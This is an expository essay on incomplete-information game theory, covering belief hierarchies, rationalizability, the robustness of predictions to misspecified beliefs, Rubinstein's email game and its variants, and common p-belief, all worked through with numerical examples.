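# How Predictions in Games Depend on Players' Beliefs About Beliefs: The Email Game, Critical Types and the Uniform-Weak Topology

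## Types, beliefs about beliefs, and rationalizable actions

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. In many games, the players do not know everything that affects their payoffs. A bidder in an auction does not know what the object is worth to her rivals, and two firms thinking of entering a market may not know how large it is. Economists call these games with incomplete information. To analyse one, a modeller has to specify what each player believes about the unknown facts, what she believes about the other players' beliefs, and so on without end, because each player is trying to predict rivals who are also trying to predict her.

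Modellers cannot observe all of this, so in practice they write down a small model, often with only a few possible beliefs for each player, and hope that the true beliefs are close enough to the ones they assumed. The question is whether their predictions about behaviour still hold when the two differ slightly.

In *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) collect several well-known cases from economics in which changing the assumptions about beliefs changes the prediction. An auctioneer who faces bidders with independent valuations has to leave them some profit, but if the valuations are slightly correlated, he can extract all of it. Two bargainers who agree at once in the standard model may delay if they hold different beliefs about who will make the next offers. In an earlier paper, *Uniform topologies on types* (2010), the same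 four economists warn that the usual practice of modelling uncertainty with small models may produce "spurious predictions".

### From types to hierarchies of beliefs

Two players, Ann and Bob, face a finite set Θ of possible *payoff states*. A payoff state θ specifies everything about the payoffs that the players may be unsure of. In papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi proposed combining all the relevant facts about a player, including the player's beliefs, into a single object, the player's *type*. In current usage, a type fully describes what a player believes about the payoff state and the other player's type. A *type space* lists each player's possible types and assigns each type tᵢ of player i a belief πᵢ(tᵢ) ∈ Δ(Θ × Tⱼ), where Tⱼ is the set of the other player's types and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions on X. Each player knows her own type but not the other's.

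The definition's apparent circularity makes it useful. Each type specifies beliefs about other players' types, which specify beliefs in turn, so a short list of types can generate beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

Chen and colleagues use an example from a 1989 paper by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. The state is good or bad, with probability 1/2 each. Someone who knows the state announces it publicly, and each of the two players independently mishears the announcement with a small probability, here 1/10. A player who heard "good" is type g, and a player who heard "bad" is type b.

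Suppose Ann heard "good". The probability that the state is good and both players hear "good" is 1/2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The probability that Ann hears "good" at all is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, Ann therefore assigns probability 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81 to the state being good and Bob having heard "good" too. The same calculation gives the other three entries of her belief:

| Ann's belief, if she is type g | Bob is type g | Bob is type b |
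|---|---|---|
| State is good | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| State is bad | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Ann's *first-order belief* is her belief about the payoff state alone. The top row sums to 0.9, so she assigns probability 0.9 to the good state. If she had heard "bad", she would assign it 0.1. Bob would assign the same probabilities after hearing the same signals.

Her *second-order belief* is her joint belief about the payoff state and Bob's first-order belief. Bob assigns 0.9 to the good state if he is type g and 0.1 if he is type b, so the table's columns can be relabeled "Bob assigns 0.9 to good" and "Bob assigns 0.1 to good". Ann thinks it 82% likely that Bob assigns 0.9 to the good state. At the third order, she assigns 0.82 to Bob being 82% sure that she assigns 0.9 to the good state, and 0.18 to his being only 18% sure of it. Her *belief hierarchy* is the infinite list of these beliefs, one for each order.

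The second-order belief has to be a joint belief about the basic facts and the other player's beliefs. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, points out that many applications depend on how the two are related. If we know only that Ann assigns probability 0.9 to the good state and 0.82 to Bob's assigning 0.9 to that state, the probability she assigns to both being true could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82. Her expected return on an investment that pays only when the state is good and Bob is confident depends on that probability.

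Each order of belief covers everything the orders below it cover, so the orders could contradict each other. The *coherence* condition rules this out by requiring the belief at order k to agree with the belief at order k − 1 on everything the latter covers. In the example, Ann's second-order belief must give the good state a total probability of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, as her first-order belief does. Every type in every type space generates a coherent hierarchy.

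It is natural to ask whether the converse holds, or whether Harsanyi's device quietly leaves some hierarchies out. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, settled the matter by constructing what economists now call the *universal type space*. It is a set T* of hierarchies in which each hierarchy corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over payoff states and the other player's hierarchies, and each such distribution to exactly one hierarchy:

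T* ≅ Δ(Θ × T*).

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a different construction in 1993, which Oyama (2015) sets out step by step in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*. They start from all conceivable hierarchies and discard the incoherent ones. A coherent player might still think that her opponent is incoherent, so they also discard the hierarchies that give positive probability to an incoherent opponent, then those that give positive probability to an opponent who has such doubts, and so on. The remaining hierarchies have *common certainty* of coherence, meaning that everyone assigns coherence probability 1, everyone assigns probability 1 to everyone's doing so, and so on. These hierarchies make up the universal type space. Every type in every model maps into this space, so types in different models can be compared by comparing their hierarchies.

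A *finite type* is one that belongs to a model with finitely many types, as g and b do. A model has a *common prior* if all the players' beliefs can be derived from a single probability distribution by conditioning on each player's own information. In the announcement example, the common prior is the distribution that generates the state and the two hearings. A type space need not have a common prior. For example, two players who disagree about the odds of the good state before any announcement would have types without one.

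The example also shows how much a small model assumes. Each player has only two possible belief hierarchies, and anyone whose first-order belief is 0.9 must have the second-order belief in the table and one particular belief at every higher order. Ann cannot suspect that Bob thinks the error rate is 15%, or that Bob suspects her of thinking so. Chen and colleagues observe that a player's first-order belief also determines all the higher ones in the standard model of applied work, in which each player learns one component of the payoff state and updates a prior. This restriction may be acceptable in the modeller's own model, but imposing it on the nearby beliefs used to check the model's predictions would defeat the purpose of the check.

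### Which actions survive

A prediction also needs an assumption about behaviour. Most of this literature uses the concept from *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007), called *rationalizability* for short. "Interim" analysis evaluates each action from the standpoint of a player who already knows her type, while "ex ante" analysis takes the standpoint before anyone has learned anything.

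The procedure removes actions round by round, separately for each type. Let G be a game, meaning a finite set of actions for each player and payoffs that depend on both actions and on the payoff state. At the start every action is available to every type, so R₀(t) contains all of a player's actions. An action a survives round k for type t, written a ∈ Rₖ(t), if a player of that type can find a *conjecture* to justify it. A conjecture is a probability distribution ν over payoff states, types of the other player and actions of the other player, and it has to meet three conditions:

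1. On payoff states and the other player's types, ν agrees with the belief of type t.
2. ν gives probability 1 to the other player's choosing an action that survived round k − 1 for his type.
3. Action a maximises expected payoff under ν.

The rationalizable actions of type t, written R(t) or R(t, G), are those that survive every round of elimination. Dekel and colleagues prove that these are exactly the actions compatible with common certainty that the players are rational and that the type space is correct.

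A simple game illustrates the procedure. Ann and Bob each choose whether to invest or stay out, with payoffs from a game in *Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006). A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets 1 if the state is good and the other player invests too, and −2 otherwise.

In round one, Ann may conjecture anything about Bob's action. The conjecture most favourable to investing is that Bob always invests. If Ann is type b, investing then pays 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7, so the procedure removes investing for type b. If she is type g, it pays 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so investing survives. Staying out survives for both types, because investing pays −2 for sure if Bob stays out.

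In round two, Ann knows that Bob will not invest if he is type b. If she is type g, investing can succeed only when the state is good and Bob is also type g, which has probability 0.81. Her expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × (−2) = 0.43, so investing survives again for type g. Further rounds change nothing. A player who heard "bad" stays out, while a player who heard "good" may invest or stay out.

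If the chance of mishearing rises to 1/4, round one goes as before, since a player who heard "good" assigns 0.75 to the good state and investing has an expected payoff of up to 0.25. In round two, the probability that the state is good and the other player is also type g is only 0.75² = 0.5625. The expected payoff from investing is then at most 0.5625 × 1 + 0.4375 × (−2) = −0.3125, so the procedure removes investing for type g. Ann is confident enough about the state to invest, but not confident enough that Bob is confident too. With a general error rate e, the highest expected payoff from investing in round two is 3(1 − e)² − 2, which is negative once e exceeds 1 − √(2/3), or about 18.4%. The first-order belief alone would permit investing up to an error rate of one in three.

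The calculation suggests a general result, which Dekel and colleagues prove. Two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same rationalizable actions in every game, even if the types come from different models. The actions that survive round one depend only on the player's first-order belief, since she may conjecture anything about the other player's action in each payoff state. The actions that survive round two depend on her belief about the payoff state and about which of the other player's actions survived round one. Those actions depend on his first-order belief, so her second-order belief determines which of her actions survive round two. Each later round adds one order of belief in the same way. A modeller interested in rationalizable actions can therefore ignore the type space and work only with hierarchies.

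The proof relies on the definition allowing Ann to conjecture that Bob's action is correlated with the payoff state, even when Bob has no information about that state. This can have odd consequences, as an example from Dekel and colleagues shows. Two states are equally likely, and neither player knows anything more. Placing a bet costs 1, and if both players bet, one pays the other 3, with the state determining who pays. Ann can justify betting by conjecturing that Bob bets exactly when the state is the one where she wins, which gives her an expected payoff of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5. Bob can justify betting by the opposite conjecture. Both bets are therefore rationalizable, although together the players are certain to lose money.

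Ann can believe that Bob's action is correlated with the state even if Bob knows nothing about the state. She does not know what leads Bob to pick one rationalizable action over another, and nothing requires her to think that it is unrelated to the state. This is the paper's reply to the fair objection that Bob's choice cannot depend on something he knows nothing about. The paper also considers a compromise that lets players' actions be correlated with each other but not with the state, and finds it unstable. Adding a bystander who knows the state and has no stake in the game makes the bets rationalizable again, because Ann can think that Bob's action is correlated with the bystander's. This seems a good defence of the definition for modellers who do not trust their own account of who knows what. But the definition also makes rationalizability permissive, so it is more useful for ruling out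 actions than for predicting which ones players will choose.

The usual alternative to rationalizability is equilibrium, in which each type's action is a best reply to what the other player's types actually do. Equilibrium predictions can depend on more than the hierarchy, but Dekel and colleagues show that an action is rationalizable for a type exactly when some type with the same hierarchy, in some possibly larger model, plays it in an equilibrium. The larger model splits each type t into copies, one for each rationalizable action a. The copy (t, a) has the conjecture that justifies a, read as a belief about which copy of the other player it faces. If every copy (t, a) plays a, every copy is playing a best reply. A similar device appears in the theory of correlated equilibrium, where, as *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (2026) notes, a recommended action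 can itself serve as a player's signal. In general the larger model has no common prior. A modeller who assumes equilibrium, but knows only the players' hierarchies and not the model they have in mind, therefore has to allow for every rationalizable action.

Two variants of the definition deal with near-ties. An action is *ε-rationalizable* if it survives when condition 3 is relaxed to require only an expected payoff within ε of the best available, in every round and for both players. The set of such actions is written R(t, G, ε). Payoffs must lie within some fixed bound for ε to be comparable across games. An action is *strictly rationalizable* if it survives with a negative ε, so that every incentive in the chain of justification holds by at least some fixed positive margin. With an error rate of 1/10, investing is strictly rationalizable for type g, with a margin of 0.43. With an error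 rate of 1/4, it is not rationalizable, but it is ε-rationalizable for any ε of at least 0.3125.

### When beliefs are close, and what follows for behaviour

For infinite hierarchies of beliefs, we need to define what it means to differ "slightly". The simplest definition compares hierarchies order by order. A sequence of types t¹, t², … converges to a type t in the *product topology* if, for each k, the k-order beliefs of tⁿ converge to the k-order belief of t. Convergence at each order means weak convergence, which treats a small shift in the other player's beliefs as a small change. In the announcement example with error rate e, after Ann hears "good", she thinks that Bob probably assigns probability 1 − e to the good state. She never thinks that he is fully certain of it while e is positive, but as e falls to zero, her second-order belief converges to that of a player who is certain of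 the good state and certain that Bob is too.

Convergence in the product topology requires the k-order beliefs to converge for each k separately, so the number of terms needed before they are close may grow without bound as k increases.

Mertens and Zamir proved that finite models can approximate any model arbitrarily closely in this sense, and they offered the result as some justification for the practice of assuming finitely many states of the world. For predicting behaviour, that justification depends on whether close hierarchies lead to similar actions, a question with two parts that have different answers.

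One half concerns actions that the limit type excludes. Suppose tⁿ → t in the product topology. Then for every game G and every action a,

if a ∉ R(t, G), then a ∉ R(tⁿ, G) for all large n.

Mathematicians call this *upper hemicontinuity*, and Dekel and colleagues showed in 2006 that it always holds. If an action is not rationalizable for t, the procedure removes it in some round k. That round depends only on the first k orders of belief, and at those orders tⁿ eventually comes as close to t as needed. Manea draws a corollary in the lecture notes *Bayesian Games*. If t has only one rationalizable action, then types close enough to t have that action and no other. So a modeller who rules out an action under the beliefs he assumed can also rule it out for beliefs close enough to them.

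The other half concerns actions that the limit type allows, and here exact ties have to be set aside. Take the announcement example at the error rate of about 18.4% where 3(1 − e)² = 2. A player who heard "good" is then indifferent at best, and investing is rationalizable. At any slightly higher error rate it is not. This kind of fragility has little to do with beliefs about beliefs. A single decision-maker who is indifferent between two options will also drop one of them after a tiny change in the payoffs, and nobody takes that as a defect of decision theory. The reasonable demand is therefore about strictly rationalizable actions. Writing R°(t, G) for the set of these, the demand is that

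if a ∈ R°(t, G), then a ∈ R(tⁿ, G) for all large n.

This is *lower hemicontinuity*. Chen and colleagues give an equivalent form that allows ties but relaxes the standard for the nearby types. If a is rationalizable for t, then for every ε > 0 it is ε-rationalizable for tⁿ once n is large. The two forms are equivalent when they are required to hold for all games and actions together.

In the announcement example, when the error rate is zero and Ann hears "good", it is commonly certain that the state is good, and both investing and staying out are strictly rationalizable. At any error rate below 18.4%, both remain rationalizable for a player who heard "good". Chen and colleagues show that mishearing of this kind is harmless in every game once it is rare enough, because the players stay nearly certain of the state at all orders at once (called common p-belief).

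Even if the types tⁿ converge to t in the product topology, an action that is rationalizable for t by a comfortable margin may not be rationalizable for tⁿ, however large n is. When an action is excluded for t, it is eliminated in some finite round, so the exclusion depends on only finitely many orders of belief and carries over to tⁿ once n is large enough. But a rationalizable action has to survive every round, so its survival can depend on every order of belief. For each tⁿ, there may be some very high order at which beliefs still differ greatly from those of t. If the effects of that difference carry down through the rounds of elimination, the action is eliminated for tⁿ. This happens in the email game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989.

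## The email game

The email game is closely related to a puzzle from computer science, the *coordinated attack problem*, which Jim Gray described in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses it to study what computers on an unreliable network can know about one another. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. But B will not attack unless he knows the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

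No number of messages is enough if each general insists on never attacking alone. If k + 1 delivered messages were enough, the sender of the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would have to attack even if that message had not arrived, so k messages would also be enough. Repeating the argument shows that zero messages would be enough, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

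This proof assumes that each general attacks only if certain that the other will too. Few real generals would demand such certainty, and the proof doesn't apply to one who accepts a small risk of attacking alone. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) drops this assumption. Its players only maximise their expected payoffs, and they still fail to coordinate.

### Two states and a chain of messages

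Ann and Bob each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The payoff state is a or b. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Bob plays safe | Bob plays risky |
|---|---|---|
| State a, Ann plays safe | M, M | 0, −L |
| State a, Ann plays risky | −L, 0 | 0, 0 |
| State b, Ann plays safe | 0, 0 | 0, −L |
| State b, Ann plays risky | −L, 0 | M, M |

The players want to both take the safe action in state a and both take the risky action in state b. A player who takes the risky action alone loses L, while a player who takes the safe action never loses anything. Rubinstein assumes that L > M > 0 and that state b has a prior probability p below 1/2.

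Only Ann learns the state. If it is b, her computer automatically emails Bob's, which sends back a confirmation. Ann's computer then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability ε, independently of the others. If the state is a, neither computer sends anything. Each player's screen then shows how many messages their own computer has sent, and the players choose their actions without seeing each other's screens.

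Each player's type is the number on their screen. Ann₃ means Ann when her screen shows 3, and Bob's types are written the same way. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, lists the possible outcomes, and the right-hand column below adds their probabilities for ε = 0.1 and p = 0.49.

| State | Types | Probability | With ε = 0.1, p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Ann₀, Bob₀ | 1 − p | 0.51 |
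| b | Ann₁, Bob₀ | pε | 0.049 |
| b | Ann₁, Bob₁ | p(1 − ε)ε | 0.0441 |
| b | Ann₂, Bob₁ | p(1 − ε)²ε | 0.0397 |
| b | Ann₂, Bob₂ | p(1 − ε)³ε | 0.0357 |

The list is infinite. Every type except Ann₀ appears in two neighbouring rows and cannot tell which one is true. Bob₀ does not know whether Ann had nothing to send or her first message failed. Ann₁ does not know whether Bob received her message.

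Each delivered message adds a level of knowledge. Ann₁ knows that the state is b. Bob₁ knows it too, and knows that Ann knows it. Ann₂ knows that Bob knows it, but not that Bob knows that she knows that he knows it. If the state is b, the computers send 1/ε messages on average, so with a failure rate of one in a thousand the players typically have hundreds of levels of knowledge. For any k, types far enough along the chain have the same first k orders of belief as a player for whom state b is common certainty. The types along the chain therefore converge to that player's type in the product topology.

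If state b were common certainty, the risky action would be strictly rationalizable, because its payoff is M if the other player takes it too, while the safe action's payoff is 0.

### Why both players always play safe

Rubinstein proved that there is only one equilibrium in which Ann plays safe in state a, and that in this equilibrium both players play safe whatever their screens show. The proof works through the chain of types one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses M = 2, L = 4 and p = 0.49, and the figures below use the same values with an added failure rate of ε = 0.1.

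Ann₀ plays safe by assumption. Bob₀ has received nothing, and by Bayes' rule he assigns state a the probability

(1 − p) / (1 − p + pε) = 0.51 / 0.559 ≈ 0.912.

Ann plays safe in state a, so playing safe gives Bob₀ an expected payoff of 0.912 × 2 ≈ 1.82. The risky action gives him −4 in state a and at most 2 in state b, so its expected payoff is at most 0.912 × (−4) + 0.088 × 2 ≈ −3.47. Bob₀ therefore plays safe.

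Ann₁ knows that the state is b. She has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message failed, which had probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's reply failed, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability she assigns to the failure of her own message is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.526.

If Ann₁'s message failed, she is facing Bob₀, who plays safe. Even if Bob₁ plays risky for sure, the risky action gives her an expected payoff of 0.526 × (−4) + 0.474 × 2 ≈ −1.16. The safe action gives her 0, so she plays safe.

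Bob₁'s computer, like Ann₁'s, has sent one message and received no answer. He therefore assigns probability 0.526 to the message having been lost, which would mean he is facing Ann₁. Since Ann₁ plays safe, he does too. By the same calculation, Ann₂, who is more likely than not to be facing Bob₁, also plays safe, and so does every later type.

A more reliable network would not help the players. When ε is small, Ann at first expects her message to arrive. If no reply comes, she knows that either her message or Bob's reply was lost, and the two are almost equally likely. Bob's reply could be lost only if her message had arrived, so the loss of her own message is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − ε). This probability falls towards 1/2 as ε falls to zero, but stays above it. With ε = 0.001, even after a thousand messages, each player thinks it slightly more likely than not that the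 last message he or she sent was lost.

### From equilibrium to rationalizability

Rubinstein assumes that Ann plays safe in state a, and with his payoffs the result needs this assumption. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, point out a second equilibrium in which both players always play risky. In state a, a player whose opponent plays risky gets 0 from either action, so Ann₀ has no reason to switch. The tie disappears if both players lose something by playing risky together in state a.

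*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses payoffs that fit the story of the generals better. In state a, the enemy is now prepared, so an attack fails even if both divisions take part. The risky action therefore yields −L in state a whatever the other player does, and the safe action always yields 0. The payoffs in state b stay the same.

Playing safe is now strictly dominant for Ann₀, which means that it is better for her whatever Bob does. The proof no longer needs an assumption about how she plays, or even the assumption that the players are in equilibrium. It becomes an instance of the round-by-round elimination that defines rationalizability:

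- In round 1, the procedure removes the risky action for Ann₀ and also for Bob₀, who would expect at most −3.47 from it.
- In round 2, it removes the risky action for Ann₁, who is more likely than not to be facing Bob₀.
- In round 3, it removes the risky action for Bob₁, in round 4 for Ann₂, and so on. Ann with t ≥ 1 on her screen loses the risky action in round 2t, and Bob with t loses it in round 2t + 1.

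Each of these types therefore has only one rationalizable action, the safe one. But they converge to a type for which the risky action is strictly rationalizable, by the margin M, so lower hemicontinuity fails. The elimination starts from Ann₀, a type that matters to Ann₅₀ only through a chain of about a hundred beliefs about beliefs.

### Smaller losses and smaller doubts

The elimination can pass from one type to the next only if the loss from playing risky alone is large enough compared with the gain from success. Ann₁ can expect at most ((1 − ε)M − L) / (2 − ε) from the risky action. This is negative whenever L > (1 − ε)M, which the assumption L > M ensures at every failure rate. If L is 1 instead of 4, with M = 2 and ε = 0.1, Ann₁ can expect up to 0.42 from playing risky. There is then an equilibrium in which Ann plays risky whenever the state is b and Bob plays risky whenever he has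 received a message, so they coordinate in state b with probability 0.9.

The result also depends on who bears the loss when only one general attacks. Ann would much rather have Bob stranded than be stranded herself, so Morris and Shin consider what happens if both bear the full loss. If L is again 4 and Bob attacks whenever he has received a message, Ann₁ still expects −1.16 from attacking without a reply. But she now expects 0.474 × (−4) ≈ −1.89 from holding back, since Bob may be attacking alone, so she attacks. Morris and Shin show that with shared losses, an equilibrium with an almost certain joint attack exists under any system of messages, provided that the enemy is sufficiently likely to be unprepared. Generals who could commit to a plan in advance could also coordinate without shared losses. The paradox requires players who have different interests and who decide after seeing their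 screens.

Even with the original payoffs, the argument requires each type to believe that its last message more likely than not failed, and whether it does depends heavily on how the messages are arranged. Morris and Shin compare the endless exchange with a simpler system in which Ann sends one message and Bob sends no confirmation. Ann expects no reply, so she learns nothing from not getting one and still believes with probability 0.9 that Bob has the message. The risky action therefore gives her an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. It is an equilibrium for both players to take the risky action whenever the message arrives, as long as ε is below M/(M + L), which is one third here.

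Dimitri showed in 2004 that unequal failure rates can have the same effect. Suppose Ann's messages fail one time in a hundred and Bob's one time in ten. When Ann gets no reply, she assigns a probability of only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09 to her own message having failed, so she can safely play risky. Grafenhofer and Kuhle keep the failure rates equal but give each player a noisy reading of the other's count. If these readings are accurate enough, there are equilibria in which players take the risky action, as well as the one in which everyone always plays safe. In some of them, one player relies mainly on the messages he has received, and the other relies mainly on her reading of his count. Coles and Shorrer find in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that larger groups can coordinate when the arrivals of different messages are sufficiently correlated.

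A limit on the number of messages also helps, although a generous limit helps very little. de Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, restates Rubinstein's result for an exchange that has to stop after a fixed number of messages. Always playing safe is still an equilibrium. There is now exactly one strict equilibrium in which Ann plays safe in state a and the players' actions depend on the state. Each player takes the risky action only after receiving every message that he or she could possibly have received. Whoever sends the final permitted message expects no answer and so has no bad news to interpret, while anyone who is still waiting for a message reasons as in the original game. For M = 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.1, the results in state b are as follows:

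| Limit on messages | Chance that both play risky | Ann's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Bob does best with a single message, because he then runs no risk. Ann does best with one message and one confirmation, for the same reason. Both prefer one message to three. With a limit of n messages, the chance of coordination is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Very long finite exchanges are therefore nearly as bad as Rubinstein's endless one, so the failure to coordinate does not depend on the exchange being infinite.

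De Jaegher mentions a suggestion that this problem may partly explain a rule of contract law. Someone who accepts an offer by letter is bound on posting the letter, before hearing that it arrived. If acceptance required acknowledgement, the parties might keep demanding acknowledgements from each other and never have a valid contract.

### Messages by choice, delays and larger groups

Real people choose whether to reply. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) therefore makes communication voluntary, with a payoff penalty for communicating. The game then has several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages. In another, Ann sends a single message and both players act on it if it arrives. In others, they exchange longer strings of confirmations. Binmore and Samuelson test whether each equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population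 following it could resist a few people who behave differently. The test eliminates only the equilibrium in which players ignore messages.

Letting players choose whether to send messages thus makes coordination possible, but not necessarily efficient. If Bob will act only after the third message, Ann has to send it. De Jaegher argues that the longer exchanges survive only because a player in this version cannot send a confirmation without having received something to confirm. Suppose players could do so. If they expect three messages and Ann sends only the third, Bob receives a confirmation of a confirmation that he never sent. Since messages are costly, Ann would have had no reason to send it if she meant to play safe. Bob should infer that the state is b and that she will play risky. If he does, Ann no longer needs the longer exchange. When such messages are possible and costs are small,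 de Jaegher finds that standard refinements of equilibrium rule out equilibria of this type with more than one confirmation.

This is reassuring for two people arranging to meet, but it does not extend to larger groups. *Three is a crowd* (De Jaegher and Rosenkranz, 2009) studies N players who gain only if all of them take the risky action. The informed player might write to each of the others and wait for each to confirm, which requires 2(N − 1) messages to arrive. Passing one message around the group and back requires only N. With five players and ε = 0.1, the chance that every necessary message arrives is 0.43 for the first method and 0.59 for the second. The refinements do not rule out the worse method, because a player who gets the usual message from the informed player cannot see that the informed player has stopped writing to everyone else.

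*Faulty Communication* (Morris 2002) finds that coordination still fails with more than two players, when they meet publicly but never all at once, and with a more realistic timing of messages. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) gives a version of the game with a continuum of players. There too, if everyone who has observed no signal plays safe, the only equilibrium is for everyone always to play safe.

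An example in Morris and Shin shows that uncertain timing can prevent a coordinated attack even when no messages are lost. Each message takes either no time or δ seconds to arrive, with equal probability, and the generals' clocks are not synchronised. The enemy is unprepared, and a general who attacks alone loses L per second, while each gains M per second when both attack. If Bob plans to attack y seconds after he receives Ann's message, then y seconds after sending it Ann thinks it only 50% likely that he has started. Since L > M, she waits until y + δ seconds after sending, when she can be sure. If Ann plans to attack x seconds after sending, Bob can be sure that she has started only x seconds after he receives the message, so he waits x seconds. In an equilibrium with an attack, x would have to equal y + δ and y would have to equal x, which is impossible. Neither general ever attacks,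 however small δ is. If they simply followed orders to attack on sending and on receiving the message, they would start at most δ seconds apart.

Morris is more cautious about voluntary communication, saying only that the result "may be robust" to strategic decisions about whether to communicate. The equilibria Binmore and Samuelson found are a good reason for this caution.

All of these variants let players reason through as many steps as the game requires. With the payoffs of Morris and Shin, excluding the risky action for Ann₁₀ takes twenty rounds of elimination. If everyone stopped after six rounds, the risky action would survive for Ann₄, Bob₃ and every later type. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz also report a result by Dulleck that players with imperfect recall can coordinate after only a few messages. Whether people reason this far, or believe that others do, is both an experimental and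 a theoretical question.

### What the paradox showed

Rubinstein took the example to show how much game theory depends on the assumption of common knowledge. Even when a large number of statements of the form "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows" are true, the players' situation can be very different from one of common knowledge. But he found it hard to imagine that a player whose screen showed 17 would refuse the risky action, as the theory predicts, when L was only slightly larger than M and ε was small. He suspected that this intuition conflicted with the theory because people do not reason by mathematical induction.

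Morris and Shin attribute much of the problem to the messages themselves. They write that the generals "would indeed be exceptionally foolish" to use the endless exchange when a single message would work better. This is convincing where players can choose how to communicate, but in many economic settings they cannot. Morris and Shin also note that small private errors in observing the payoffs, a much more natural source of uncertainty, lead to the same chain of reasoning. Looking back in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge* (2002), Morris concedes that such puzzles may seem distant from practical concerns, but argues that they help to interpret the evidence on how people coordinate under uncertainty and to explain what communication contributes.

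Counting levels of knowledge is a poor way to measure how close two people are to common knowledge, as the comparison between one message and many shows. After sending the only message in the simple system, Ann does not know that Bob knows the state, but she can play risky because she is 90% sure that he has the message. Ann₅₀ knows that Bob knows the state, and dozens of further things about what each of them knows, but she cannot play risky because she is only 47% sure that he has her last message. A better measure of "almost common knowledge" must take into account how confident the two people are at every level at once, as common p-belief does.

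## Common p-belief as approximate common knowledge

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989), published in the same year as Rubinstein's paper, proposed another way to weaken common knowledge. Rubinstein's players have full knowledge at many levels but not all. Monderer and Samet keep every level but require only belief with probability at least p at each one, instead of certainty. Liang calls this common "almost-knowledge", as opposed to "almost-common" knowledge.

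### Two equivalent definitions

A player *p-believes* an event if she assigns it a probability of at least p. An event E is *common p-belief* if every statement in this endless list is true:

1. Both players p-believe E.
2. Both players p-believe that E is true and that statement 1 is true.
3. Both players p-believe that E is true and that statement 2 is true, and so on.

A type has common p-belief of E if the parts of the list about that player's own beliefs hold. When p = 1, common p-belief is common certainty.

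Nobody can check an endless list item by item, so Monderer and Samet also gave a fixed-point definition. E is common p-belief if some event F has occurred and, whenever F occurs, both players assign a probability of at least p to E and F both being true. F is something like a public announcement that people occasionally miss. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, note that this generalises Robert Aumann's 1976 characterisation of common knowledge. They also extend the equivalence of the two definitions to players with uncountably many possible signals.

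An example in Morris's *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (1999) has six equally likely states, such as the faces of a die. Ann learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the roll. Bob learns only which of {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} contains it. Let E be the event that the roll is at most 3, and let p = 1/2.

Ann is certain of E if the roll is 1, 2 or 3. Bob assigns E a probability of 2/3 if the roll is 1, 3 or 4, and 1/3 otherwise. So statement 1 is true when the roll is 1 or 3. Statement 2 requires both players to assign a probability of at least 1/2 to the event that the roll is 1 or 3. Ann assigns this event exactly 1/2 after a roll of 1 and is certain of it after a 3. Bob assigns it 2/3 in both cases. So statement 2 is true for the same two rolls, and so is every later statement, because each repeats the same test. The fixed-point definition gives this answer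 in one step if F is the event that the roll is 1 or 3.

If p is 0.6, statement 1 is still true for a 1 or a 3. But after a 1, Ann's probability of 1/2 is too low, so statement 2 is true only for a 3. Bob never assigns more than 1/3 to a 3, so statement 3 is never true. No event F passes the fixed-point test either.

The two definitions agree in general. Whenever a suitable F occurs, both players p-believe E, so statement 1 is true. They also p-believe that E and F are both true, and F implies statement 1, so statement 2 is true. Each later statement follows in the same way. Conversely, let F be the event that every statement in the list is true. Each statement implies the one before it, so a player's probability that E and the first k statements are all true cannot rise as k grows. When F occurs, this probability is at least p for every k, so its limit, the probability that E and F are both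 true, is also at least p.

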